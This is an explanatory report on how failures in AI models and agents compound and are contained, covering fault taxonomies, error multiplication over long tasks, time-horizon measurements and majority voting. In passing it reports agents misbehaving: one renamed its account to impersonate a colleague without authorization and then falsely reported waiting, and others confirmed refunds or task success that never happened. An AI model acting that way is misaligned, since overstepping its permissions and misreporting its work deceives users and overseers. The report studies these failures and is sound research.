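# How failures in AI components compound and are contained in larger systems

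## What counts as a failure in an AI component

An artificial intelligence (AI) system in commercial use consists of the chips that do the arithmetic, the models that run on them, the programs that call the models, and the hosted services that customers reach over the internet. Any part that can fail separately is a component. A small defect in one component may have no noticeable effect, or it may bring down the whole system. Dependable computing, the branch of engineering that studies which of these happens and why, is decades older than the AI systems to which researchers now apply it.

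A large language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word or word fragment (a token), and it writes by repeating that prediction. An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. Software around the model, often called the harness, passes its output to tools such as a browser or a database and feeds the results back until the task ends. An orchestrator is an agent that divides a task, assigns the pieces to other agents and combines what they return. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues point out in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) that those agents generally cannot see the full task. A mistake by the orchestrator therefore affects all of them.

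### Fault, error and failure

Everyday speech uses "failure", "error" and "fault" interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) gives the usual technical definitions. A failure is an event in which the service a component delivers departs from correct service in a way others can observe. An error is the wrong internal state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the cause of the error, or what investigators judge the cause to be.

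Not every fault produces an error, and not every error produces a failure. A bug in code that never runs is a dormant fault. If a program overwrites a wrong number before reading it, the error has no consequences. Spare components may also stop an error from causing a failure, sometimes by luck, since most systems contain some unplanned duplication.

The scheme applies at each level of a system, because a component's failure is a fault for whatever contains it or depends on it. Suppose a cosmic ray strikes a memory chip and flips one bit of a number that a language model uses. The strike is the fault and the flipped bit is the error. If the chip then outputs a wrong result, the chip has failed, and the model running on it has a fault. The model's calculation now contains wrong values, and if they change its output, the model has failed. Suppose the output now gives the wrong date for a flight.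 An agent stores that date (an error) and books the wrong flight (a failure), and the travel service that runs the agent fails its customer.

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a real example of this chain. The fault was a misconfiguration that the company deployed in August 2025 to some of the servers that run its Claude models. It caused an internal error, in which the servers occasionally assigned a high probability to tokens that should rarely appear in the context. The failure was what users saw, such as Thai or Chinese characters in answers to English prompts, or obvious syntax errors in code.

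Calling something a failure requires a standard of correct service, and that standard may itself be defective. Avižienis and colleagues accept that a service can meet its written specification and still be unacceptable, so people may dispute whether a failure occurred. This problem is common with agents, whose specification is often a sentence or two of instructions. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) make the specification explicit with four items: the outcome the task requires, the conditions that must hold throughout, the actions the agent may take, and its budget. Their running example comes from a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, for the location of some code, then copy the code and start a server. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to a different colleague, and spent the remaining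 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The fault was the decision to rename the account, and the error was the agent's continuing assumption that Alex had received the question. The run failed on its outcome, because the agent copied nothing, and on its actions, because the task did not authorize the agent to alter the user directory.

In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah et al. (2026) sorted 385 real faults in agent systems into 34 types. They attributed the differences from faults in ordinary software to configuring a model, keeping state over many loops, and calling outside tools.

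### How components fail

A component can fail by halting, as a dead chip does. It can also deliver its result too early or too late, which Avižienis and colleagues call a timing failure. For example, a model call may return after its caller has stopped waiting. If the component delivers wrong information on time, such as a model returning the wrong date, that is a content failure.

Engineers often prefer components that halt when they fail, because a missing result is easy to notice. Content failures are more troublesome, particularly when no warning comes with them. In the 2004 taxonomy, a "silent failure" is a component that sends nothing. Recent work on AI agents instead uses the phrase for a wrong output delivered as if it were correct, with no alarm, and this report uses that meaning from here on.

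A component can also fail by giving different receivers conflicting information. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, Lamport, Shostak and Pease described generals who must agree on a plan by messenger while traitors among them send conflicting messages. With oral messages alone, the loyal generals can reach agreement only if they make up more than two-thirds of the group, so tolerating one traitor requires at least four generals. Engineers now call any such inconsistency a Byzantine failure, even if it is unintentional. Language models can produce one by chance because their output involves random sampling. Two agents that ask the same model the same question may receive different answers and proceed from incompatible premises.

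### Why plausible wrong answers are the hard case

The stray Thai characters were easy to notice, but most failures of language models are fluent, relevant to the question and wrong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the way developers train and grade models, which rewards guessing because a guess sometimes earns a mark and an admission of uncertainty earns none.

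The wording of an answer gives little help in spotting guesses. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged in only 24.7% of wrong answers, compared with 11.1% of right ones. Hedging scored 0.56 as a way to tell the two apart, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agents also misreport their own actions. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) describes an airline agent that confirmed a $686 refund when the database held no record of it. On one suite of app-based tasks, such false claims of success made up 75.8% of failures among agent designs that explicitly announce completion. A second language model may not catch these claims, because in the same research, models acting as judges took confident wording as evidence that the task was complete.

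Studies of failed runs also find that most failures are silent. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems, of which 72 ended with a wrong output and 23 with no answer. In 68 of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those no agent acted on it. The exact shares are provisional because a language model annotated the runs and no one checked how well its labels agreed with human judgment. *MAESTRO* (2026), an evaluation suite for such systems, classes about 75% of failures as silent, but this category is broad and includes more cases of missing or underspecified content than of wrong facts.

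Language models can also turn a visible failure into a silent one. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a personal-assistant system in which one malformed character cut a request short. The server rejected the request with HTTP error 400, the standard code for a bad request. A logging mistake then put the error message where the next model call expected material from the system's stored notes, and the model wrote an analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", named after a company that hosts AI models. The system sent this invented analysis to its user as a routine digest. Wu's record covers 22 incidents in a single system, which Wu also runs, so it is evidence that such chains occur but little evidence of how often. Ordinary software can also turn a visible failure into a silent one. Wang and colleagues found that the model provider's content filter crashed the orchestrator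 in 26 of 58 runs of one agent team, and in 25 of those 26 the harness still printed a final answer that no agent had produced. That count comes from a plain text search of the logs and does not depend on the annotation.

Tools are another source of failure. A tool may return a well-formed result with a success code but a wrong number, which can make the agent's answer wrong too. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), agents warned about a suspect value still gave a wrong answer 70.1% of the time. A short instruction permitting the answer "cannot be determined" cut that rate to 18.2%, with large differences between models. The agents had noticed the warning, since many mentioned it, but they supplied a number by default.

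### Reliability and its neighbors

A component can be reliable, in that it rarely fails, without being robust enough to handle unusual inputs. For example, a model may read ordinary invoices almost perfectly but misread one with an odd layout. Reid and colleagues warn that small changes in phrasing or spelling can dramatically alter an agent's performance, so a low failure rate on familiar inputs is weak evidence of robustness.

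Fault tolerance is the ability to keep delivering correct service while faults are present. A system can have it even if its components are mediocre, as long as it detects their errors or outvotes them. But when spare components mask every failure, operators may not notice that the spares are running out. Practical systems that mask failures therefore generally detect errors as well, according to Avižienis and colleagues.

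Graceful degradation means continuing to operate with reduced service, such as slower answers or a smaller model in place of the usual one. It works best when users know that the service is reduced. Switching to a weaker model without telling them may only replace an outage with a silent failure.

### Independence, and what a system needs from its parts

Two failures are statistically independent if one occurring does not change the probability of the other. The probability that both occur is then the product of their separate probabilities. Two components that each fail on one request in 100 will fail together on one request in 10,000 if their failures are independent, but on one in 100 if the same cause is behind every failure of both.

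How much a component's failure matters depends on how the system's parts are arranged. Some systems fail if any part fails, as when one model call extracts a figure and the next uses it. Others keep working as long as one part does, as when either of two servers can handle a request.

| Two components, each failing on 1% of requests | System fails if failures are independent | System fails if failures always coincide |
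|---|---|---|
| Both must work | 1.99% | 1% |
| One suffices | 0.01% | 1% |

When two components fail on the same requests, a system that needs both fails slightly less often than it would if the failures were independent, because the bad requests overlap. But a system that uses one as a spare for the other gets no benefit from the spare, which fails on the same requests. Redundancy, meaning more components or capacity than the work needs, therefore helps only to the extent that the components fail independently.

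Silent failure complicates the second row. If one of two servers halts, the caller can use the other, but if one of two models returns a wrong answer, the caller has two answers with no indication of which is correct. One correct component is therefore no longer enough, and designers use methods such as voting.

### From one part to the whole

Local failures become system failures in three ways. The simplest is accumulation. When a task depends on many parts or steps all working, the chance that at least one fails grows with their number, even if each one rarely fails.

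A shared cause makes several components fail at once. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical bank with five fraud-detection agents, all variants of one base model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model misclassifies, so all five agents miss the fraud, and their agreement makes the transactions look safe.

In a cascade, one component's failure makes others fail. In another invented case from Reid and colleagues, a forecasting agent misreads "10.5K units" on a chart as "105K". A purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, a planning agent rearranges the factory, and a logistics agent books trucks and warehouses. These later agents do their jobs competently, but they rely on the wrong figure. Cascades can also spread through workload, as when a server stops and its neighbors have to take on its tasks.

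It is hard to tell from the outside why several agents failed together. Suppose ten agents answer a question and all give the same wrong answer. They may have erred independently, but that is unlikely. If each agent errs independently on one question in ten, all ten err together once in ten billion questions, and on an open-ended question they would also have to choose the same wrong answer. This estimate assumes that all questions are equally hard. On a question that each agent gets wrong nine times in ten, all ten fail about 35% of the time, even if their errors on that question are independent. But if the question is hard for all ten in the same way, that difficulty is itself a shared cause of their errors.

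The investigator can distinguish the two remaining explanations, copying and a shared blind spot, by running the ten agents again without letting any see another's answer. Reid and colleagues note that agents can influence each other even through a vote if they can observe the votes already cast. If the wrong answer now turns up only once or twice, most of the agents had been copying. If all ten repeat it, they share the cause, and the investigator can look for it by varying the model, the instructions and the source documents one at a time. Changing the model is the least conclusive of these tests, because models from different developers often have overlapping training text.

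Some cases belong to two routes at once. In 10 of the runs that Wang and colleagues studied, a managing agent gave its team a garbled or substituted version of the user's task. This was a cascade from the manager to the team and a shared cause of failure among the team members. Separating the members or adding another would not have helped, since each would have worked from the same wrong brief. Catching the error required comparing the brief with the original request.

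## How errors multiply over a sequence of steps

Many agent tasks are chains in which each step uses the result of the one before. Suppose such a task has n steps, each step goes wrong with probability p, and the task succeeds only if every step goes right. The first step succeeds with probability 1 − p. If the steps fail independently, the first two both succeed with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and every further step multiplies the result by 1 − p once more. The chance of completing the task is therefore:

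success = (1 − p)^n

An agent that errs on 1% of its steps completes a 100-step task about 37% of the time, because 0.99^100 is about 0.37. It averages one error per run, but some runs contain two or more, which leaves 37% of runs with none.

| Error rate per step | Success over 10 steps | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Length at which success is 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 | about 7 steps |
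| 1% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 steps |
| 0.1% | 99% | 90% | 37% | 693 steps |
| 0.01% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 steps |

The last column comes from solving the formula for n, which gives n = ln(s) / ln(1 − p) for a success rate s. When s is 50% and p is small, n is about 0.69 divided by p. An agent therefore needs an error rate of about 7 in 10 million per step to succeed half the time on a million-step task. Designers can approach such rates with less accurate models, for example by having several model calls vote at each step.

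Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, point out that small gains in accuracy per step can produce large gains in task length. A model that improves from 99% to 99.9% gains less than one percentage point on a single-step test, but by the same formula, the length of task it can complete half the time grows from 69 steps to 693. Halving the error rate doubles that length. Task length can therefore keep growing exponentially while scores on short tests appear to level off.

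### The argument that long tasks must fail

Critics of language models have used the same formula to argue that the models cannot do long tasks. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, made a well-known version of this argument in his slides for a March 2023 debate at New York University, one of which is titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". Autoregressive models write one token at a time, so the steps in this version are tokens, and a long answer has thousands of them. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000 tokens, a 1,000-token answer would be free of errors only 37% of the time.

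The conclusion depends on four assumptions: every step is necessary, the error rate is constant, errors are independent, and nothing corrects them. Sinha and colleagues adopt similar assumptions from LeCun as a simplification to derive their formula for task length, but their experiments contradict some of them.

An error in one step often doesn't affect the result. It usually doesn't matter if a model writes "big" where "large" would have been slightly better. If only 10 of the 100 steps in the example matter, the success rate rises from 37% to 90%. Many real tasks also have several correct plans, so an agent can leave the expected path without making a mistake. The assumption that every step must be right is most realistic for exact work such as keeping a running total, where one wrong entry makes the result wrong.

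Error rates vary between steps, too. Suppose a task has 99 easy steps, each with an error rate of 0.1%, and one hard step that the agent gets wrong half the time. The agent completes the task 45% of the time, and making every easy step perfect would raise that to only 50%. The number of steps is a poor guide to the chance of success on a task like this. The error rate may also drift up or down as the agent works through a task, and researchers disagree about which.

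Errors are rarely independent, since an agent that misreads its instructions tends to make many related mistakes in the same run. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in one run out of ten and gets 10% of the steps in that run wrong, but makes no errors in the other nine. The average error rate is still 1% per step, but the agent now completes 90% of its 100-step tasks, because nearly all the errors occur in runs that have already failed.

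Correcting errors has a similar effect. If an agent corrects nine errors in ten before they do harm, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1%, and its success rate over 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. But agents do not always correct their work well. When Sinha and colleagues told models to recheck their earlier results at every turn, the Gemma3 models improved at first, but the extra text used up the space available for the conversation, and their accuracy later fell more sharply than before. Qwen3 models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

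Success is more likely than the formula predicts if some steps are dispensable, errors cluster or errors get repaired, and less likely if the error rate climbs during the task. Even if all four premises held, the argument would show only that success becomes unlikely at a fixed error rate once a task is long enough. Developers can lower the error rate, so the argument does not rule out success at any particular length.

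### Time horizons and the constant-hazard model

Researchers can seldom count the steps in a realistic task, and two agents may divide the same task differently. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures a task's length by how long it takes a person. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and averages the times of the successful attempts. Where it has no reliable human times, it uses estimates. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, each AI agent then makes six independent attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve relating the agent's success rate to human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can run unattended. Agents are typically several times faster than people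 on the tasks they complete.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for the shape of these curves. He used the hazard rate from survival analysis, the statistical study of how long things last. A hazard rate is the chance of failing in the next small stretch of a task, given no failure so far. Because that chance is conditional on the earlier steps having succeeded, the hazard rate can describe chains whose steps are not independent.

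Ord's model assumes that an agent's hazard rate is constant throughout a task, with the task's length measured by how long it would take a human. Success then declines exponentially with task length, as in radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

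Under the model, the horizon for success rate a is ln(a) / ln(b) times the horizon for success rate b. The 80% horizon should therefore be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about one-seventh of it, and the 99% horizon about one-seventieth. An agent that can do ten-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks of about nine minutes.

METR's measured ratios are lower than the 0.32 that a constant hazard implies. In its 2025 data, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered close enough to 0.32 given the noise. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's figures at release, as recorded by the forum user tdko, were 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes, a ratio of 0.18. Ruiqi Zhao (2026) refitted METR's data on individual runs in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, and the reported slopes imply ratios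 between 0.21 and 0.29 for the five leading models on METR's first task suite and between 0.10 and 0.25 for ten on its second. The models attempted largely the same tasks, so these are not 15 independent pieces of evidence, but all 15 ratios are below 0.32, which means the agents are less reliable on short tasks than a constant hazard would imply.

Estimates of the horizons have become long and imprecise. A note by METR (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. Its author claims to have no idea whether the true figure is 3.5 hours or 6.5. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimates are imprecise because the newest models solve some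 of the hardest tasks in the suite, which leaves METR with too few failures to locate an upper limit.

When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its task suite. In November it added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's own account of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes the relevant capabilities as getting harder to measure.

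METR also warns that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work, and that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work because software can score them. It does not publish a 99% horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

Still, the growth is far larger than these uncertainties. According to Lee, GPT-3.5 could complete tasks that took a programmer about 30 seconds, and even the low end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 is 600 times as long. That is hard to reconcile with any argument that treats the error rate as fixed.

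### Does the hazard fall during a task?

Ord abandoned the constant-hazard model in February 2026, after Gus Hamilton fitted METR's data with a more flexible curve called the Weibull distribution. Its formula for the chance of success on a task of length t is:

success = exp(−(t / s)^k)

Here s sets the scale and k describes how the hazard changes as the task goes on. If k is 1, the hazard is constant and the curve is Ord's original one. The hazard falls if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1.

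Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, found this agreement convincing because an extra parameter always lets a curve fit at least as well, but would not by itself put every estimate on the same side of 1. The values for AI agents clustered around 0.6, with little change from older models to newer ones, while the value for humans was about 0.37. On this reading, an agent that gets through the early part of a task is less likely to fail in each later stretch, and the effect is stronger for people. Newer models had a lower hazard throughout the task, but it did not fall any faster as they worked.

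The choice of curve has little effect near the 50% horizon but a very large one at high reliability. The table compares three curves for a hypothetical agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours. METR fits the log-logistic curve, and a slope of 0.8 is typical of Zhao's estimates for recent leading models.

| Curve | 80% horizon | 99% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3.2 hours | 8.7 minutes |
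| Log-logistic, slope 0.8 | 1.8 hours | 1.9 minutes |
| Weibull, k = 0.6 | 1.5 hours | 31 seconds |

The last two curves differed even more in Hamilton's fits, where Ord reports that the 99% horizon was 20 times shorter under the Weibull than under the log-logistic. The log-logistic fitted the data slightly better, but Ord considered the Weibull slightly more plausible in advance, and neither reason is strong enough to settle so large a disagreement. Ord therefore calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". Anyone who needs an agent to be that reliable has to test it on many tasks of the relevant length, because METR's headline number gives little guidance.

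### A mixture of easy and hard tasks

If the hazard falls along a curve fitted to METR's whole task suite, that does not show that it falls within any one task. Each task has only one length, so the curve compares success on short tasks with success on different, longer ones. If tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, the curve's hazard can fall even though the hazard within every task is constant.

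Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy, with a constant 10% chance of failure per hour, and half are hard, with a constant 90% chance per hour.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent hazard in the last hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 1% | 41% | 18% |
| 3 hours | 73% | 0.1% | 36.5% | 11% |
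| 4 hours | 66% | 0.01% | 33% | 10% |

The apparent hazard falls from 50% to 10% because hard tasks contribute almost no successes beyond the first hour. The successes that remain in the average are mostly on easy tasks, whose hazard was 10% from the start.

Real agents face such mixtures. METR reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Ord raised the problem in a 2025 footnote, before he changed his mind about the hazard.

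Zhao proves that if the slope of a log-logistic curve is 1 or less, some mixture of constant-hazard tasks reproduces the curve exactly. The slope is 1 or less whenever the 80% horizon is at most a quarter of the 50% horizon, which is true of nearly all the leading models on METR's second suite. Such a mixture can also produce a Weibull curve with k below 1. In one of Zhao's simulations, every task had a constant hazard, so the true k was 1, but the tasks differed in difficulty and the fitted k was 0.53. Even a hazard that rises within each task can produce these curves if the tasks are varied enough. More data of the same kind would not resolve the ambiguity, because it remains even if the curve is known perfectly.

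### What repeated runs can reveal

Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information, because they show how much tasks differ. In the example above, two runs of an easy one-hour task both succeed 81% of the time, and two runs of a hard one both succeed 1% of the time. The average is 41%, which is also the success rate of a single run on two-hour tasks. The rates match because, if the hazard is constant, two one-hour runs of a task are as likely to both succeed as a single two-hour run is to succeed.

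Suppose that tasks of the same length are all equally hard, and that the hazard really does fall. Every one-hour task then has a 50% chance of success, so two runs both succeed 25% of the time. On the same overall curve, the success rate for a single run doesn't fall to 25% until the task is about six and a half hours long.

Zhao uses this contrast to test whether the hazard changes within tasks. The test takes the rate at which two runs at a given task length both succeed, then finds the longer task length at which a single run succeeds equally often. If the longer length is twice the original, the hazard is constant. If it is more than twice the original, the hazard falls within tasks, and if it is less than twice, the hazard rises.

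The test requires several assumptions, none of which Zhao could verify from METR's data. Repeated runs of the same task must be independent. If a server problem hits two runs that start together, their results will agree for a reason unrelated to the task, which makes the hazard appear to rise. To reduce this risk, Zhao also ran the comparison using only runs from different batches. The spread of difficulty must be the same for short and long tasks, and the choice of which tasks to rerun must not distort it. Zhao's estimates also assume that the overall curve is log-logistic. Finally, a one-hour task must behave like the first hour of a longer one. No task in the data appears at two lengths, so checking this would require new experiments.

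Zhao found no evidence for a falling hazard. No model's 95% interval lay entirely on the falling side in any of the main analyses, though this does not rule out a falling hazard. For the five leading models in METR's first data release, the comparison between batches gave intervals entirely on the rising side. For example, the matching task length for GPT-5 was 1.23 times the original, with an interval from 1.09 to 1.45, whereas a constant hazard would give 2.

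The results from the second release are less clear. Zhao could compare batches for only five leading models, and three had intervals within the range for a rising hazard. The interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 1.21 to 2.07, which includes a constant hazard. When Zhao used only tasks with measured human times, none of the ten leading models had an interval entirely within the rising range. The same was true of the six models that could be tested on only tasks with estimated times.

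These results are weaker than the proof about curves, which doesn't depend on the assumptions about METR's data and so holds even if the estimates are wrong. Zhao's check for correlation between runs had little power to detect it, and enough remaining correlation would overturn the finding for the leading models. The work is a single-author preprint, and AI assistants did much of the derivation and coding, which Zhao then checked.

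A rising result would also be ambiguous. Mistakes may build up within a task and make later failure more likely, or difficulty for an AI agent may grow faster than human working time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, give some reason to take the second possibility seriously. In their analysis of 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty for AI barely increased between tasks of 2 minutes and tasks of 30 minutes but grew steadily outside that range, so an extra minute of human time does not add the same risk at every task length. Difficulty rose much less from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

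### Do earlier mistakes cause later ones?

Experimenters can avoid much of this ambiguity by lengthening one task while keeping each step the same. Sinha and colleagues did this by giving a model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. At each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The model did not have to plan or recall outside facts, so most of its failures came from carrying out known steps incorrectly.

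Nearly all the models performed the first step almost perfectly, but by turn 15 even the best model in this first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per step would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the runs went on. The researchers scored each turn by whether the model updated its previous total correctly, even if that total was already wrong, so this decline did not come from counting the same mistake repeatedly.

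The decline could occur because the model handles any long conversation less well, or because its own earlier mistakes make further mistakes more likely, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. To separate these explanations, they rewrote the conversation history to include a chosen share of wrong answers and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was below its starting level, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, and since the conversation length stayed the same, the mistakes caused this further drop.

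Very large models such as Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B-Instruct largely overcame the problem of length, and were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But they too became less accurate when the history contained mistakes. Sinha and colleagues suggest that because models are trained to continue text in the most likely way, a history full of errors leads them to make more.

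Self-conditioning affects two of the four premises, because it makes the error rate vary and makes errors cluster. It does not make the first error more likely, because until then the history contains no errors. If a single mistake ruins the task, as the multiplication formula assumes, later errors do not change the success rate. Self-conditioning lowers the success rate in tasks where an agent could have recovered, because an early error makes further errors more likely when the agent needs to repair the first.

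The thinking versions of Qwen3, which were trained with reinforcement learning to write out their reasoning before each answer, were the exception. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The researchers suggest two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may train a model to aim for correct answers rather than likely continuations. The software also removes the reasoning from earlier turns, which may help the model approach each turn afresh. In the reasoning the researchers inspected, the models did not refer back to their earlier answers. Ordinary models asked to reason step by step still became less accurate as the share of mistakes in the history rose. The test covered only one family of thinking models, so the result may not hold for others.

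Gemma3-12B also stayed accurate for longer when the researchers showed it only its most recent turns. Deleting old turns works for a running total because the latest total holds everything the model needs, but it would fail on a task where the model had to remember an instruction from the beginning.

Writing out reasoning also greatly increased the number of steps a model could complete in a single turn. Even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers without doing so. When they wrote out their reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, with at least 80% of the totals correct. If the error rate were constant and errors were independent, GPT-5's result would correspond to about one error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to current ones.

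Addition is far simpler than most work people give to agents, and Sinha and colleagues say that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. They also looked for self-conditioning in failed runs from three more realistic agent tests. They estimate that similar patterns appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online store), and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks described in text). In one WebShop run, the agent kept rewording its search and paging through irrelevant results until it had no chance of success. The researchers judged these cases from other people's annotations of the runs, and they acknowledge that deciding which steps were correct is subjective. Unlike the addition experiment, this survey cannot show that the earlier mistakes caused the later ones.

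## Repeating the work and taking a vote

An agent that errs on 1% of its steps completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time, but it need not attempt each step only once. A designer can have it do every step three times and accept the answer that at least two attempts share. Take a step with two possible answers, such as approving or rejecting an invoice, and let each attempt be wrong with probability p, independently of the others. The vote goes wrong if all three attempts are wrong, which has probability p³. It also goes wrong if exactly two are, which has probability 3p²(1 − p), because any of the three could be the correct one. The sum is:

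failure rate of the vote = 3p² − 2p³

At p = 1% this is about 0.03%, or one step in roughly 3,400. The chance of completing all 100 steps rises from 37% to about 97%, but voting takes three times as many model calls.

| Error rate of one attempt | Error rate of a three-way vote | Error rate of a five-way vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0003% | 0.000001% |
| 1% | 0.03% | 0.001% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 0.9% |
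| 40% | 35% | 32% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% |

On a two-way choice, voting helps only when p, the chance that a single attempt is wrong, is below one half. For a majority vote of three independent attempts, p minus the vote's failure rate is p(1 − p)(1 − 2p), which is positive when p is below one half and negative when it is above. Voting makes the more likely answer even more likely to win, so if a component is usually wrong, adding votes makes the result wrong more often.

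The timing of the votes also matters. Suppose the designer runs the whole 100-step task three times and votes once, on the final result. Each run is right only 37% of the time. If the result is a yes or a no and every failed run gives the wrong one, the vote is right about 30% of the time. Voting at every step also uses 300 steps but succeeds 97% of the time, because errors at any single step are rare and the other two runs usually outvote them.

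### When there are many possible wrong answers

Most questions have more than one wrong answer, so voting can pick the correct answer even when the agent is usually wrong. The correct answer only has to be more likely than any single wrong answer. Suppose an agent gives the correct answer 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. The correct answer is four times as likely as any other, so with enough attempts it will almost always get the most votes.

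When errors are scattered, a vote also exposes many failures that would otherwise go unnoticed. With three attempts by this agent, the correct answer gets a majority 35% of the time and a wrong answer gets one 17% of the time. In the remaining 48% of cases, all three answers differ. Software can detect that disagreement and ask for more attempts or call a person.

Voting stops helping when one wrong answer is more likely than the correct one. If each attempt has a 40% chance of giving the correct answer and a 45% chance of repeating a common misconception, adding more votes makes the misconception more likely to win.

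Counting votes on open-ended questions also requires a way to tell whether two answers are the same. A program that looks for exact matches would count "$1,200" and "1200 dollars" as different answers, splitting the votes for the correct amount. Two correct paragraphs of prose or long computer programs will almost never match exactly.

### When the vote counter can fail

So far we have assumed that the component that counts the votes never fails. The mathematician John von Neumann dropped that assumption in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (lectures 1952, published 1956). In his model, every part of a computing machine, including the parts that take majority votes, gives the wrong output with some fixed probability. A machine with a single output wire can then never be more reliable than the last part before that wire.

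If v is the voter's own error rate and its three inputs are each wrong with probability p, the error rate after the vote is:

v + (1 − 2v)(3p² − 2p³)

Von Neumann analyzed a signal that passes through many rounds of triplication and voting. If the voters err 1% of the time, a signal that starts with a 20% error rate improves to 11%, then 4.4%, 1.6% and 1.1%, and settles just above the voters' own 1%. If they err 20% of the time, even a signal that starts with a 5% error rate gets worse every round, and its error rate approaches 50%, where the signal carries no information. The threshold between these outcomes is a voter error rate of one in six.

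That threshold applies to the most favorable case, in which all three inputs should carry the same message. In a working circuit, many parts combine different messages, so one wrong input can make the output wrong, with no duplicate inputs to outvote it. Von Neumann's rigorous construction, which alternates computing with voting, therefore works only if each part errs much less often, under 0.73% of the time. Keeping the final error rate to 2% requires parts that err no more than 0.41% of the time.

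It also needs an impractical number of parts, because each extra step in the longest chain of operations roughly triples the total. Von Neumann calculated that a chain of 160 steps would take about 2 × 10^76 parts, somewhat more than the estimated number of electrons in the universe.

His second design, multiplexing, carries each message on a large bundle of wires instead of one. The bundle means "yes" if at least 93% of its wires are on and "no" if at most 7% are, and anything in between counts as a malfunction. After each operation, a restoring stage pulls the bundle back toward unanimity. In the simplest version, this stage shuffles the wires, groups them in threes and takes a majority vote in each group. Without the shuffling, wires that share a source could end up in the same group, and their shared errors could survive the vote. Because no single part decides the result, a large enough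 bundle can make the final error rate as low as the designer likes, provided each part errs less than about 1.07% of the time.

Von Neumann estimated that, with parts that err 0.5% of the time, an operation on bundles of 1,000 wires would malfunction about 3% of the time. With 10,000 wires, it would malfunction a few times in ten billion. A computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes that had to run for eight hours between errors would need bundles of about 14,000 wires. Making the bundles 25% larger would make the computer 1,600 times more reliable. He considered the method impractical for the technology of the time, but less impractical for components as small and numerous as nerve cells.

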